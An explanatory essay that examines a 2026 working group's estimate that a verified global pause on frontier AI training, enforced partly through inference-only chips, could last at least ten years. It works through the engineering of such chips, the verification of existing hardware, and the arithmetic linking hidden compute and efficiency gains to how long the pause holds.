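# How long a global pause on frontier AI training could last: the ten-year estimate in the October 2026 report

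## What the report proposes and what its ten-year estimate says

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to the development of AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Proposals differ mainly in what developers would stop doing and how outsiders would know they had stopped. On 9 October 2026, the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, which has 26 members, published a report of about 200 pages on an international pause with verification. The pause would apply to frontier AI training, meaning the computation that produces a model more capable than the best existing ones. The group estimates that such a pause, properly implemented, could last at least ten years.

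Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and logician, and Will Fithian, a statistician, organised the group. Both are at the University of California, Berkeley. The members come from several disciplines. One of them, David Krueger, is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who also founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risk. He therefore advocates a pause as well as studying whether one is feasible.

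The group's scenario assumes that national leaders want to pause, provided they can be confident that other countries are pausing too, or that they would detect a defection in time to respond. The report is about how to give them that confidence. People in the AI industry had described much the same problem a few months earlier. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that a real pause would need companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support work on such tools, but did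 not ask for a pause.

Whether there is the political will for a pause is a separate question. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that American voters now want AI development itself to stop, and points out that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November. That is evidence of a backlash in one country, but we can infer little from it about what the US government would sign, and nothing about what the Chinese government would.

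### Training, inference and efficiency

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers run data through the model, measure its errors, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat this many times. Inference is running a model after training, for instance to answer a question or write software, and it does not change the parameters. Nearly everything the public does with AI is inference, so a halt to frontier training could leave existing services in place.

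Training and inference also have different hardware requirements. The calculations within a training step run in parallel, but every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin. For this reason, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, a model with a trillion parameters has to fit into the combined memory of tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) communicating as one system. This difference makes it at least conceivable to build a chip that does inference well but can hardly do training.

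Any estimate of duration depends mostly on two further quantities, training compute and training efficiency. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, and it rises as researchers find better methods and better data, even if nobody builds another chip. The annual efficiency factor, g, is the number by which the compute needed for a given capability is divided each year. If g were 3, to pick a number purely for illustration, a capability would take a third of today's compute in a year, a ninth in two years, and about one part in 59,000 in ten years. Someone who wanted to violate a pause but had far too few chips in its first year might therefore have more than enough by its last.

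### The hardwired pause

The working group calls its plan a "hardwired" pause because much of the enforcement would come from the chips themselves. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models and are physically unsuited to training new frontier ones. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a design of roughly this kind, with the model's parameters laid down in metal wiring. As the replacements arrived, governments would retire the training-capable AI chips made before the pause. Until they finished, the pause would also depend on verification. Krueger stresses that the new chips could not be used to advance frontier AI even if they were stolen, seized or smuggled abroad. To cheat, a government would have to hide many old chips or secretly manufacture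 more training-capable ones.

Older proposals leave the chips as they are and limit their use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out one such agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of extinction risk from AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, uses that agreement as its model. Under the agreement, states would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold. They would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and install hardware mechanisms to verify that nobody used the chips for prohibited training. They would also restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes it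 easier to spread one training run over many sites.

Research is restricted because a compute threshold weakens over time. If training becomes more efficient, a run just below the limit produces a more capable model each year. Inference-only chips would remove part of this problem, since better training methods are of little use on a chip that cannot train. They would not address hidden older chips, which would become more useful for training every year. While most pre-pause chips remain in service, a hardwired pause would therefore depend on much the same monitoring as a threshold regime. Its advantage would come only later, if those chips are replaced.

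Both approaches would let people keep using existing models because, according to *The Closing Window*, these models are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers created models that were, inference would also need supervision, which could include verifying that chips run only approved, non-dangerous models. Chips that can run only approved models would build this check into the hardware, but somebody would still have to decide which models to approve, and that decision would probably be harder the later a pause began.

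### What the ten-year figure claims

The estimate of "at least" ten years is a minimum that assumes proper implementation, and the group says the actual length also depends on how quickly training efficiency improves and on other factors. If a signatory kept back a large store of training chips and the pause collapsed in its fourth year, that would not disprove the estimate, because the pause would not have been properly implemented. The estimate is therefore not a forecast of how long a pause agreed in 2027 would last. A forecast would be lower, because it would have to allow for sloppy implementation and for governments changing their minds.

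The strength of the ten-year claim depends on what counts as proper implementation. On a narrow reading, it means that governments carry out the plan by switching production, finding and retiring the old chips, and keeping inspectors in place in the meantime. The claim is then substantial, because some chips will escape even a diligent search and the pause is supposed to hold anyway. On a broad reading, proper implementation also means that no one manages to hide much. This reading assumes one of the main points in dispute, so the ten years follow rather easily.

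The ten-year estimate also depends on when the pause starts. If the pause forbids a fixed capability, such as superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), each year of ordinary progress before the pause leaves a violator with less work to do to reach that capability. An estimate that held for a pause starting in 2027 might therefore not hold for one starting in 2030.

Ten years also does not look like a target chosen because safety needs exactly that long. Krueger, for one, calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium".

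For comparison, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this idea with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has committed to delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

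### Enforcement, willingness and safety

The ten-year estimate is mainly about how long governments could enforce a pause, rather than how long they would choose to keep it or how long safety would require it. It concerns the number of years for which secretly training a frontier model while appearing to comply would remain infeasible. That number depends on quantities that are hard to measure, such as the number of hidden chips and the rate of efficiency gains.

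Each government's willingness to pause depends on what it expects of the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses two rival powers that both gain if both hold back, though either puts itself at risk by holding back alone. Their agreement lasts only as long as each would have time to respond if the other secretly moved ahead. This time shrinks even if both comply, because compute keeps growing during the pause and a secret programme would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. Cheaper monitoring, a faster response or verified commitments on safety can lengthen the period of cooperation.

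Enforcement would weaken considerably more slowly under a hardwired pause, because chips made during the pause would add nothing to a secret training run. It would still weaken, since a gain in training efficiency helps a violator just as extra chips would. A government that expected enforcement to fail in the tenth year would also have reason to start hedging well before then. States would therefore probably keep a pause for less time than they could enforce it, though no one yet knows how much less.

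The numbers in Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, are easy to misread. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the proposal as a delay of superintelligence to 2040, which sounds longer than ten years. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. The agreement runs for eleven years, and the full pause lasts for five of them.

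Opinions differ widely on how much time safety requires. Amodei has argued that if pacing gave developers "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock quote the passage and leave open whether that would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He adds that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so international coordination is probably unavoidable. Scher and colleagues would hold development back, potentially for decades, until it can proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

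This disagreement is partly about the goal, since greatly reducing a risk is a more modest aim than making it very small. It is also about how fast safety research would move, which is a matter of judgement because nobody has a measurement that would settle it. A pause that could be enforced for ten years would be ample by Amodei's standard, might satisfy Lifland's, and could fall well short of what MIRI has in mind. Amodei also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The working group's estimate bears only on feasibility, so someone could accept all its numbers and still think a pause undesirable.

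A longer pause is not automatically safer. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause from which nobody learns anything only adds risk if compute stays constant. The added risk equals the length of the pause multiplied by the hazard of living with the current model. If compute grows, this result changes because the developer can catch up after the pause, and the timing of the pause then matters a good deal. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start adds 0.0282 of accumulated hazard during the wait and avoids 0.201 afterwards, mainly because the early model is not yet very dangerous. The added and avoided hazards are equal for a pause that begins in month 12.8, and any later pause raises the total risk. These figures describe a single leading laboratory that stops for one year, and they cannot simply be scaled up to a ten-year global pause.

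The same paper notes a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ends. Inference-only chips would reduce this risk, because a decade's production of them could not be used to train the next model. Any better training methods discovered in the meantime would still be available.

### The order in which to check the estimate

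The replacement chips come first because, if engineers could turn inference-only chips back into training chips, each year's production would add to what a violator could use, and a calculation based on a shrinking pre-pause stock would be worthless. The arithmetic comes next, and it converts two inputs into a number of years. The first input is the compute ratio, R, which is the compute needed at the start of the pause to reach a forbidden capability, divided by the compute a violator could use. The second is the annual efficiency factor, g, which is worth checking separately because errors in it compound. Over ten years, the difference between g = 2 and g = 3 grows to a factor of almost 58.

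Hidden computing power sets the denominator of the ratio. According to Krueger, the group's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. A government could also attempt an overt breakout, in which it openly leaves the agreement and tries to train a stronger model before others can respond. The outcome would then depend on how many training chips it still had and how quickly the others reacted.

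## Checking that the replacement chips cannot train frontier models

Krueger points out that current AI chips can train or run any model. The halt in production that begins a hardwired pause would therefore also cut off the supply of chips that companies now buy for inference. Until manufacturers had replacements ready, AI services would have to run on chips made before the pause.

Much of what those chips do could in principle move to the replacements. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) attributes the two-thirds figure to Positron AI, which sells inference servers. The company has an interest in a high figure, and a share of workloads is not quite the same as a share of chips, but inference is unlikely to be a small part of the total.

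Recent projects give some idea of how long the replacements would take. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the two companies developed their inference chip in nine months, which is very quick for a new chip. The start-up Taalas wires a model's parameters directly into its chips. According to *AI baked into silicon*, it needs about two months to produce a chip for a new model because it changes only two of roughly 100 metal layers. Installation could also be fast, since Positron says that a modular data centre can be serving a model 90 to 120 days after it has land and power. These figures don't include the time needed to make millions of replacement chips, which is probably the slowest stage. It seems reasonable to guess that large shipments would take a year to begin, and that the new chips would take several more years to outnumber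 the old ones.

Many chips that companies sell for inference today would not qualify as inference-only, because they could still train models, though badly. They read a model's parameters from memory, so those parameters can be changed, and training consists largely of the same multiplications as inference. *‘Those two jobs need different physics’* (Athow and Hale, 2026) quotes the chief executive of the chip company Rebellions as saying that training and inference "need different physics", but this claim is about which chips work best for each job.

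Over ten years of production, the difference could decide whether the pause holds. Suppose, for illustration, that an inference chip can train at one hundredth of the efficiency of a current GPU, and that manufacturers make ten million of them. Anyone who could gather and connect them all would have the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs for training, so the design has to be safe even when chips are combined in large numbers.

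### What training needs and inference does not

A model consists of many layers, and the main operation in each is a multiplication by a large table of parameters, W. Inference uses a forward pass, in which each layer takes an input x, computes Wx and passes the result on. Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error in the model's answer and works back through the layers. At each layer, it multiplies an error signal δ by W with its rows and columns swapped to get the signal for the previous layer. It also multiplies δ by the stored input x to calculate how to change W.

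Training therefore needs parameters that can change, circuits for the backward pass, memory for intermediate results such as x, and links fast enough to combine the adjustments from many chips. A chip designer can try to remove or limit each of these.

The most drastic constraint is to fix the parameters in metal, so that every adjustment requires a new batch of chips. At two months a batch, a training run with 100,000 adjustments (an illustrative number) would take almost 17,000 years. A milder option keeps the parameters in ordinary memory and adds a lock that accepts only models with an approved digital signature. Operators could switch between approved models without buying new hardware. But a government that wanted to cheat would have the chips and years to try to break the lock, and a method that worked on one chip might work on every chip of that design.

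Leaving out the backward pass removes about two-thirds of the computation in training, by a common rule of thumb. The designer can also keep x inside the chip, where no other machine can read it. A violator could get around these restrictions by making small random changes to the parameters, running the model forwards, and keeping the changes that improve its answers. Each run would give very little information about how to adjust billions of parameters, so this method would need vastly more runs than ordinary training, and it would still need parameters that can change.

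Limiting memory is a weaker constraint. A standard training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, while inference needs two or fewer. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is about 16 terabytes for training and at most two for inference, before counting intermediate results. A chip with little writable memory is therefore poorly suited to training. But inference also needs writable memory to store a record of the text the model is processing, and longer tasks need more of it. A violator could also train with less memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, though training would be slower.

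The effect of slow links is easy to overestimate. Suppose that each adjustment to the same trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. Sending it over a link that carries 400 gigabytes per second takes five seconds, so 100,000 adjustments take about six days. At 100 megabytes per second, the same traffic takes 63 years. But researchers have been working on methods that let groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. If the groups could do so once every 500 adjustments without losing anything, the 63 years would shrink to under seven weeks. In practice they would lose something, though better methods would probably reduce the loss over time.

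Limits on memory and links, and to some extent the lack of a backward pass, therefore multiply the cost of training by some factor, which a decade of research could reduce. Better training methods would not let anyone change parameters that are fixed in a chip's metal. Keeping the replacement chips safe for ten years will therefore depend mostly on their fixed parameters.

### What Taalas's chip shows

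The closest thing to such a chip today is Taalas's HC1, unveiled in February 2026. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion parameters. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), the HC1 produces 16,960 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second on about 200 watts. That is roughly 48 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs and 8.5 times as fast as Cerebras's very large chip. The HC1 is faster because the model's parameters are built into its circuit, while a GPU has to fetch them repeatedly from separate memory. If the comparison is for a single user's request, as such comparisons often are, the advantage in total output would be smaller, because a GPU can serve many users at once.

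The HC1 does have one adjustable part. It accepts small add-ons called LoRA adapters, which change a model's behaviour without changing its original parameters. An adapter replaces W, a table of the model's parameters, with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of width 16 adds only 131,072, or less than one per cent. Companies use adapters to fit a general model to their own work.

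The part of the chip that accepts adapters is the main concern for a pause. Someone with a few training chips could train an adapter elsewhere and load it. An adapter is also small enough that the trial-and-error method might work on the chip itself, though it would be hopeless for a whole model. The result would probably be a specialist version of an old model, not a new frontier model, because nearly all of the parameters would stay the same. It could still be dangerous if the adapter removed the model's safeguards. Regulators could require signatures for adapters or forbid them, but this would make the chips less useful.

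It is much less clear that the approach works for frontier models, and some of the HC1's advantage might disappear at that scale. At the HC1's density, a trillion parameters would need 125 chips drawing about 25 kilowatts, and the chips would have to pass results to one another quickly. Many large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A GPU system can keep the rest in fairly cheap memory, but a hardwired system needs a circuit for every parameter, including those that are idle most of the time.

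Taalas also did not have to design the HC1 to withstand a hostile government. Every hardwired chip contains a complete copy of its model, and a well-equipped laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph the wiring. Recovering billions of parameters this way would be laborious, and pointless for Llama, whose parameters Meta publishes. It might be worth the trouble for a secret frontier model, because a violator with hidden training chips could start from the stolen model instead of from nothing. Krueger is therefore right that the hardware could not advance the frontier even if stolen, but the model inside it might help a violator do so.

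Companies are already interested in making such chips. On 6 August 2026 the chipmaker AMD said that it would buy Taalas for an undisclosed sum and that it expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter if regulators approved. The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* suggests that Google plans a similar chip. If these companies succeed, much of the engineering could be complete before any government signs an agreement.

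### Guarding the old chips during the replacement

Until the replacement was well advanced, governments would have to check that operators used the old chips only for inference, or switch those chips off.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes the main technical options. Inspectors could recompute a sample of the work, or ask for zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. They would also have to account for any computation that the operator had not declared. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do this. Devices on the network cables record the data going in and out, and the operator commits in advance to a record of the work that nobody can rewrite later. Inspectors then pick entries at random and rerun them on isolated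 machines. If the operator declared ordinary inference but was training a model, the recorded traffic should not match the rerun.

The tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert, but his conclusion is plausible because without such tools an inspector could not easily tell what a running cluster was doing. The tools would allow the data centres to start up again. Lui supports further work on them but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into checks that permit only inference. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is harder but would let some training continue.

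As hardwired chips replaced the old ones, the verification system would have less to cover. The remaining work would be finding undeclared old chips, which is a separate problem.

### Using permitted inference to help training

A chip that can never train a model can still produce material for training one. This matters in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides a reinforcement learning system into three parts: a generator, which runs the model to produce attempts; an environment, which scores them; and a trainer, which adjusts the model's parameters. The model may make from a few to several hundred attempts at each question, SemiAnalysis writes elsewhere. Generating these attempts takes more than 90 per cent of the running time, according to *APRIL* (2025), a paper that proposes a way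 to speed up generation.

Generation is inference. If a violator could move all of it to permitted chips, the hidden training chips would do only the remaining tenth of the work, and a secret stock could support up to ten times as much reinforcement learning. That is about the same as two years of efficiency gains at g = 3. Tenfold is an upper limit because the 90 per cent is a share of time, not of arithmetic operations. The earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would not benefit.

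In ordinary reinforcement learning, though, the attempts should come from a current or recent version of the model being trained. Companies can already place the generators far from the trainer. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) describes a system that keeps training on fast links and sends the distant generators small patches with the changed parameters, tracking which version each one is running. A hardwired chip cannot accept such a patch, except perhaps as an adapter. It would keep producing attempts from the old approved model while the secret model diverged from it. Chips with a signature lock would also reject the patch, but only while the lock held.

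A cruder method would still work, in which the violator has the approved model attempt millions of programming or mathematics problems, keeps the answers that pass an automatic check, and trains a new model on them. A single HC1 running continuously would produce about 535 billion tokens a year, so quantity would not be an obstacle. Most of the output of an eight-billion-parameter model would be useless, but the approved models in a real pause would be far stronger. The selected answers can be better than the approved model's typical answers, so a model trained on them might outperform it. To repeat the process, the violator would have to run the new model on hidden chips to generate new attempts. Permitted inference could therefore keep the hidden computing needed for the first round low, but it would help much less with later rounds.

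The approved models could also do research. A model that writes good code can help design and test better training methods, which would raise g for everyone, including violators. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions uncontrolled automated AI research as one reason authorities may need the power to restrict inference as well as training.

Governments could watch for both kinds of help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes running automatic classifiers over the prompts, tool use and outputs of all inference to detect prohibited research. The same approach might detect an operator generating training data on a large scale, though a million solved programming problems look much like ordinary business use. The main weakness, which the paper also identifies, is that classifiers work only on monitored chips. Inference needs relatively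 few chips, so governments would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident. Hardwired chips may make this harder, since they are fast, use little power and would still work if stolen.

Estimates of how long a pause would last should therefore count the help that permitted chips can give to hidden training as part of the violator's compute.

### Whether anyone would want the chips

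Krueger says the plan would not wreck the American economy. The economic argument for the replacement chips is that a pause would remove their main commercial drawback, which is that the model hardwired into a chip can become obsolete before the buyer recovers the chip's cost. While leading developers release new models every few months, such a chip is a bad bet for most buyers. If the best permitted model stayed the best for five years, the buyer would have five years of faster and cheaper inference to pay for the chip. *AI baked into silicon* argues that these chips already make sense for companies that have settled on one model and use it heavily. Under a pause, many more companies would be in that position.

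Hardwired chips would leave users with ageing models. Nexithon Technologies raises this objection about the present market, where a hardwired chip starts to age on its first day in service. A pause would remove the worst of this problem, because no better frontier model would come along. But a model fixed in 2028 would still contain no information about the laws, software and medical findings of 2033. Users could supply documents with their questions, and adapters could correct some errors. Security flaws would be a bigger problem. If somebody found a way to bypass the model's safeguards, the method would work on every chip with that model until the owners installed a filter or an adapter, or replaced the hardware.

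A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on buyers expecting the pause to last. A company that expected it to collapse after two years would be foolish to buy chips that take four years to pay for themselves. It would instead lobby to keep its GPUs. The pause would then depend on inspectors for longer, which would make an early collapse more likely. Governments could prevent this by subsidising the new chips or setting a firm date for retiring the old ones, but they would have to act early, when confidence in the agreement would probably be lowest.

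## Calculating how long a pause holds as training gets more efficient

Suppose governments control nearly every training chip, but a violator has hidden a few. At first, the hidden chips would take too long to train a forbidden model, but each gain in training efficiency shortens the time they need. The pause fails once they can train one in a reasonable time. The calculation below illustrates how these quantities interact, using round numbers except where a source is credited. The working group's own calculation may use different inputs and a different definition of failure.

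### The basic relation

Let N be the training compute needed to reach the forbidden capability with the methods available on the first day of the pause. Let A be the training compute that the violator could use. The compute ratio, R, is N divided by A, so R = 1,000 means the violator has a thousandth of the compute it needs.

Each year of progress divides the compute needed by g. After t years the violator needs N / gᵗ, and it succeeds at the time T when this has fallen to A:

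N / gᵀ = A, which is the same as gᵀ = R

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln R / ln g

Here T is the number of years the pause holds and ln is the natural logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, the gap starts at ln R and shrinks by ln g each year. With R = 1,000 and g = 3, the violator is short by a factor of 333 after one year, 111 after two and 1.4 after six. The gap closes a few months into the seventh year. From then on the violator can cheat, though it may not choose to.

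The table gives T for a range of values, in years.

| Compute ratio (R) | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 22.7 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 28.4 | 16.6 | 10.5 | 5 |
| **R needed for ten years** | 58 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 10 billion |

The bottom row shows how much the result of the same search for chips depends on g. At g = 1.5, a violator with a fiftieth of the compute it needs would be held back for almost ten years. At g = 10, governments would have to leave it with less than a ten-billionth of that compute to hold it back for ten years. That is probably less than one chip, a limit no inspection system could enforce.

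### Why efficiency matters more than hidden chips

Moving down one row of the table multiplies R by ten, which inspectors would achieve by finding nine-tenths of the violator's hidden chips. This lengthens the pause by ln 10 / ln g years, which is 3.3 years at g = 2, 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. The increase is the same however long the pause would otherwise have lasted. Finding nine-tenths of the remaining hidden chips is presumably harder and would add only the same amount of time again.

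*Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, while Krueger's figure is more than 99.9 per cent. That leaves 1.5 per cent hidden in one case and less than 0.1 per cent in the other, a difference of at least fifteenfold. All else being equal, hiding one-fifteenth as many chips would lengthen the pause by about 2.5 years at g = 3, or 3.9 years at g = 2.

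A change in g, by contrast, affects every year of the pause. Going from g = 2 to g = 3 shortens any pause in the table by 37 per cent, so ten years become 6.3 and twenty become 12.6. Unlike a mistake about hidden chips, which shortens every pause by the same number of years, a mistake about efficiency takes more years off a long pause than a short one.

This makes "at least ten years" a demanding claim. Suppose R is 10,000 and g is equally likely to be 2 or 3. The pause then holds for either 13.3 or 8.4 years. The average is 10.8 years, but there is an even chance that the pause lasts less than ten. To support a minimum of ten years, the calculation has to give more than ten years with pessimistic values of both g and R, not just with central estimates.

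### What the compute ratio has to include

R depends on more than the share of chips that governments fail to find. If one chip in a thousand stays hidden, R is 1,000 only when training the forbidden model would have taken every AI chip in the world for as long as the violator is prepared to run its own chips. In practice, companies divide the world's chips among many models and a great deal of inference.

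Suppose the largest training run before the pause used one per cent of the computation that all AI chips could do in a year. A violator with 0.1 per cent of the chips would need only ten years to repeat that run with the original methods. R for a one-year run would then be 10, and at g = 3 the pause would hold for 2.1 years instead of 6.3. Even if a search locates 99.9 per cent of all chips, calculating how long the pause would hold also requires the size of the forbidden training run.

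The length of the violator's training run also matters, because training compute is the total used over the whole run, and fewer chips can supply the same total by running for longer. If A is the compute the hidden chips can supply in one year, T is the date on which a successful one-year run could begin, and the model would be ready a year later.

The violator would gain little by starting on the first day and training for the whole decade, because work done with early methods is worth much less than work done with later ones. If a run has to keep the methods it started with, the run that finishes soonest lasts 1 / ln g years, or about 17 months at g = 2 and 11 months at g = 3. Starting earlier would mean training with worse methods, and starting later would delay the run by more time than the better methods save. With R = 1,000 and g = 3, the best run starts after 6.4 years and finishes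 after 7.3.

This makes inspectors' work harder, because a patient violator could keep most of its chips in storage for years, where they would draw no power and give off no heat. The signs of a working data centre might appear only in the last year or so. Governments that rely on those signs would have much less warning than the length of the pause suggests.

If permitted chips supplied training data that halved the work left for hidden chips, R would also halve, which at g = 3 would shorten the pause by about seven and a half months.

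### When the violator's compute changes

The hidden stock need not stay constant. Let h be the factor by which the violator's compute changes each year: h = 0.9 means that it loses a tenth, and h = 2 means that it doubles. After t years the violator has A × hᵗ, and the gap closes when (g × h)ᵀ = R. The relation becomes

T = ln R / ln(g × h)

This holds when g × h is greater than 1. If the product is 1 or less, the violator loses chips at least as fast as training becomes more efficient, and the gap never closes. The next table shows the effect for R = 1,000, again in years.

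| Change in the violator's compute | h | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half is lost each year | 0.5 | never closes | 17.0 |
| A tenth is lost each year | 0.9 | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| No change | 1 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Grows by a fifth each year | 1.2 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Doubles each year | 2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Chip failures extend the pause, but not by much at ordinary rates. At g = 3, losing a tenth of the chips every year adds about eight months. The extension may be even shorter, since chips in storage probably fail more slowly than chips in use, and the violator has good reason to store them. A cautious estimate would keep h close to 1 unless there was evidence of faster losses.

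Secret production could shorten a pause more. If the violator's compute doubled every year, a pause that would have held for ten years at g = 2 would hold for five. But a constant yearly factor may exaggerate the effect of a single hidden factory, because a factory's output does not usually double each year. If the factory instead added as many chips each year as the violator originally hid, the pause would hold for 4.7 years at g = 3, compared with 3.9 years under annual doubling. Converted replacement chips would count in the same way.

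*Agreements Have a Clock* treats compute growth differently. The inputs to its scenario are assumed, not measured. Compute doubles every six months, so h is 4, and a follower that starts six months behind a halted leader needs 12 months of full-speed work to catch up. If both sides comply for two years before the follower breaks the agreement, the follower needs only 5.74 months to catch up. These times are short because the follower is a rival country's main AI programme, which has far more compute than a hidden programme would.

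By then compute has grown sixteenfold, but the catch-up time has only about halved. One reason is that the model includes diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace of progress at a given capability. The simple formula leaves this out. It assumes that better methods arrive at the rate g whatever the violator does, and calculates only when the violator's chips can use them. That is reasonable if other people publish the methods, but if the violator must discover them itself with few chips, the formula will probably give too short a time.

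### Choosing the end point

All these durations depend on which model counts as forbidden. The pause could be considered over when someone trains a model that matches the best one from before it. The compute this takes is relatively easy to estimate, because somebody has already trained such a model. But matching the frontier does not count as frontier training. Matching it would matter mainly to a violator that had no access to a leading model and wanted one it could modify. A government whose own companies were at the frontier might have had such a model from the start.

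A later end point is a model that passes the old frontier by some margin. Effective compute is a convenient way to measure the margin: it is the compute that a training run would have needed with the methods available when the pause began. If the forbidden model needs m times as much effective compute as the old frontier model, and R is the ratio for merely matching that model, then

T = ln(m × R) / ln g

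For m = 10 and R = 1,000, the pause holds for 13.3 years at g = 2 and 8.4 years at g = 3. If matching the frontier were the end point, the figures would be 10.0 and 6.3 years. Two people who agree about hidden chips and efficiency could still give estimates two or three years apart because they count different events as failure.

A margin of m = 10 is convenient, but nobody has shown that serious danger begins there. If the pause is supposed to prevent superintelligence, m would have to cover the whole distance from the old frontier to superintelligence, which nobody knows how to measure in compute. This uncertainty matters somewhat less because the added time grows only with the logarithm of m. At g = 3, m = 10 adds 2.1 years to the time for matching the frontier and m = 10,000 adds 8.4. A thousandfold disagreement about m therefore changes the result by 6.3 years, which is still more than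 half of the ten-year estimate.

A violator that already has the old frontier model could continue training it instead of starting from nothing. We assume, generously to the violator, that new training simply adds to the old. A model with ten times the old model's effective compute then requires nine more units of work instead of ten, which saves about five weeks at g = 3. A model with only twice the effective compute requires one more unit instead of two, which saves about seven and a half months. Having the old model therefore helps most when the forbidden model is only slightly better.

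The last part of the distance may also take longer than a constant g implies. *Agreements Have a Clock* attributes about 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start to diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion contributes less as the follower catches up. Past the frontier, the follower has no leader to copy, although published research on training could still help.

The choice of end point also affects what governments should prohibit. *AI breakout time*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is better to choose a capability limit by how long a skilled team would need to break out of it than to freeze companies at today's frontier, prohibit a specified dangerous capability, or cap the number of GPUs or the size of training runs. If the dangerous capability is fixed, a higher limit shortens the pause because a violator has less progress to make. The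 violator also starts with more capable models, and g will be larger if those models speed up its research.

By the same reasoning, starting a pause later makes it shorter. Suppose governments wait one more year, g is 3, and the number of chips a violator could hide doubles in that year along with the world's supply. For a fixed forbidden capability, the compute needed falls to a third while the compute available doubles. R falls to a sixth of its earlier value, so the pause holds for about 1.6 years less. Since it also starts a year later, it ends more than seven months earlier than it would have without the delay.

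### When efficiency does not improve steadily

The assumption that g stays constant for a whole decade is hard to defend. If g varies, the pause holds until the product of its yearly values reaches R. For example, if R is 1,000 and g is 3 for the first two years and 1.5 afterwards, the pause lasts 13.6 years, more than twice as long as if g stayed at 3.

A model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) gives some reason to expect such a decline. It treats investment in compute as a source of progress in algorithms, which makes sense if researchers need chips to test their ideas. They apply it to the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From their model, they derive that growth in the time horizon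 must be proportional to growth in compute.

Taken literally, this would mean that progress eventually stopped if compute stopped growing, and g would drift towards 1. That would be very good news for a pause. But the calculation relies on years when compute was always growing, and the paper acknowledges that the experimental evidence it adds is limited. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. A pause on hardware would fail soonest in that case, and governments cannot use a model that excludes it to judge how much to worry about it.

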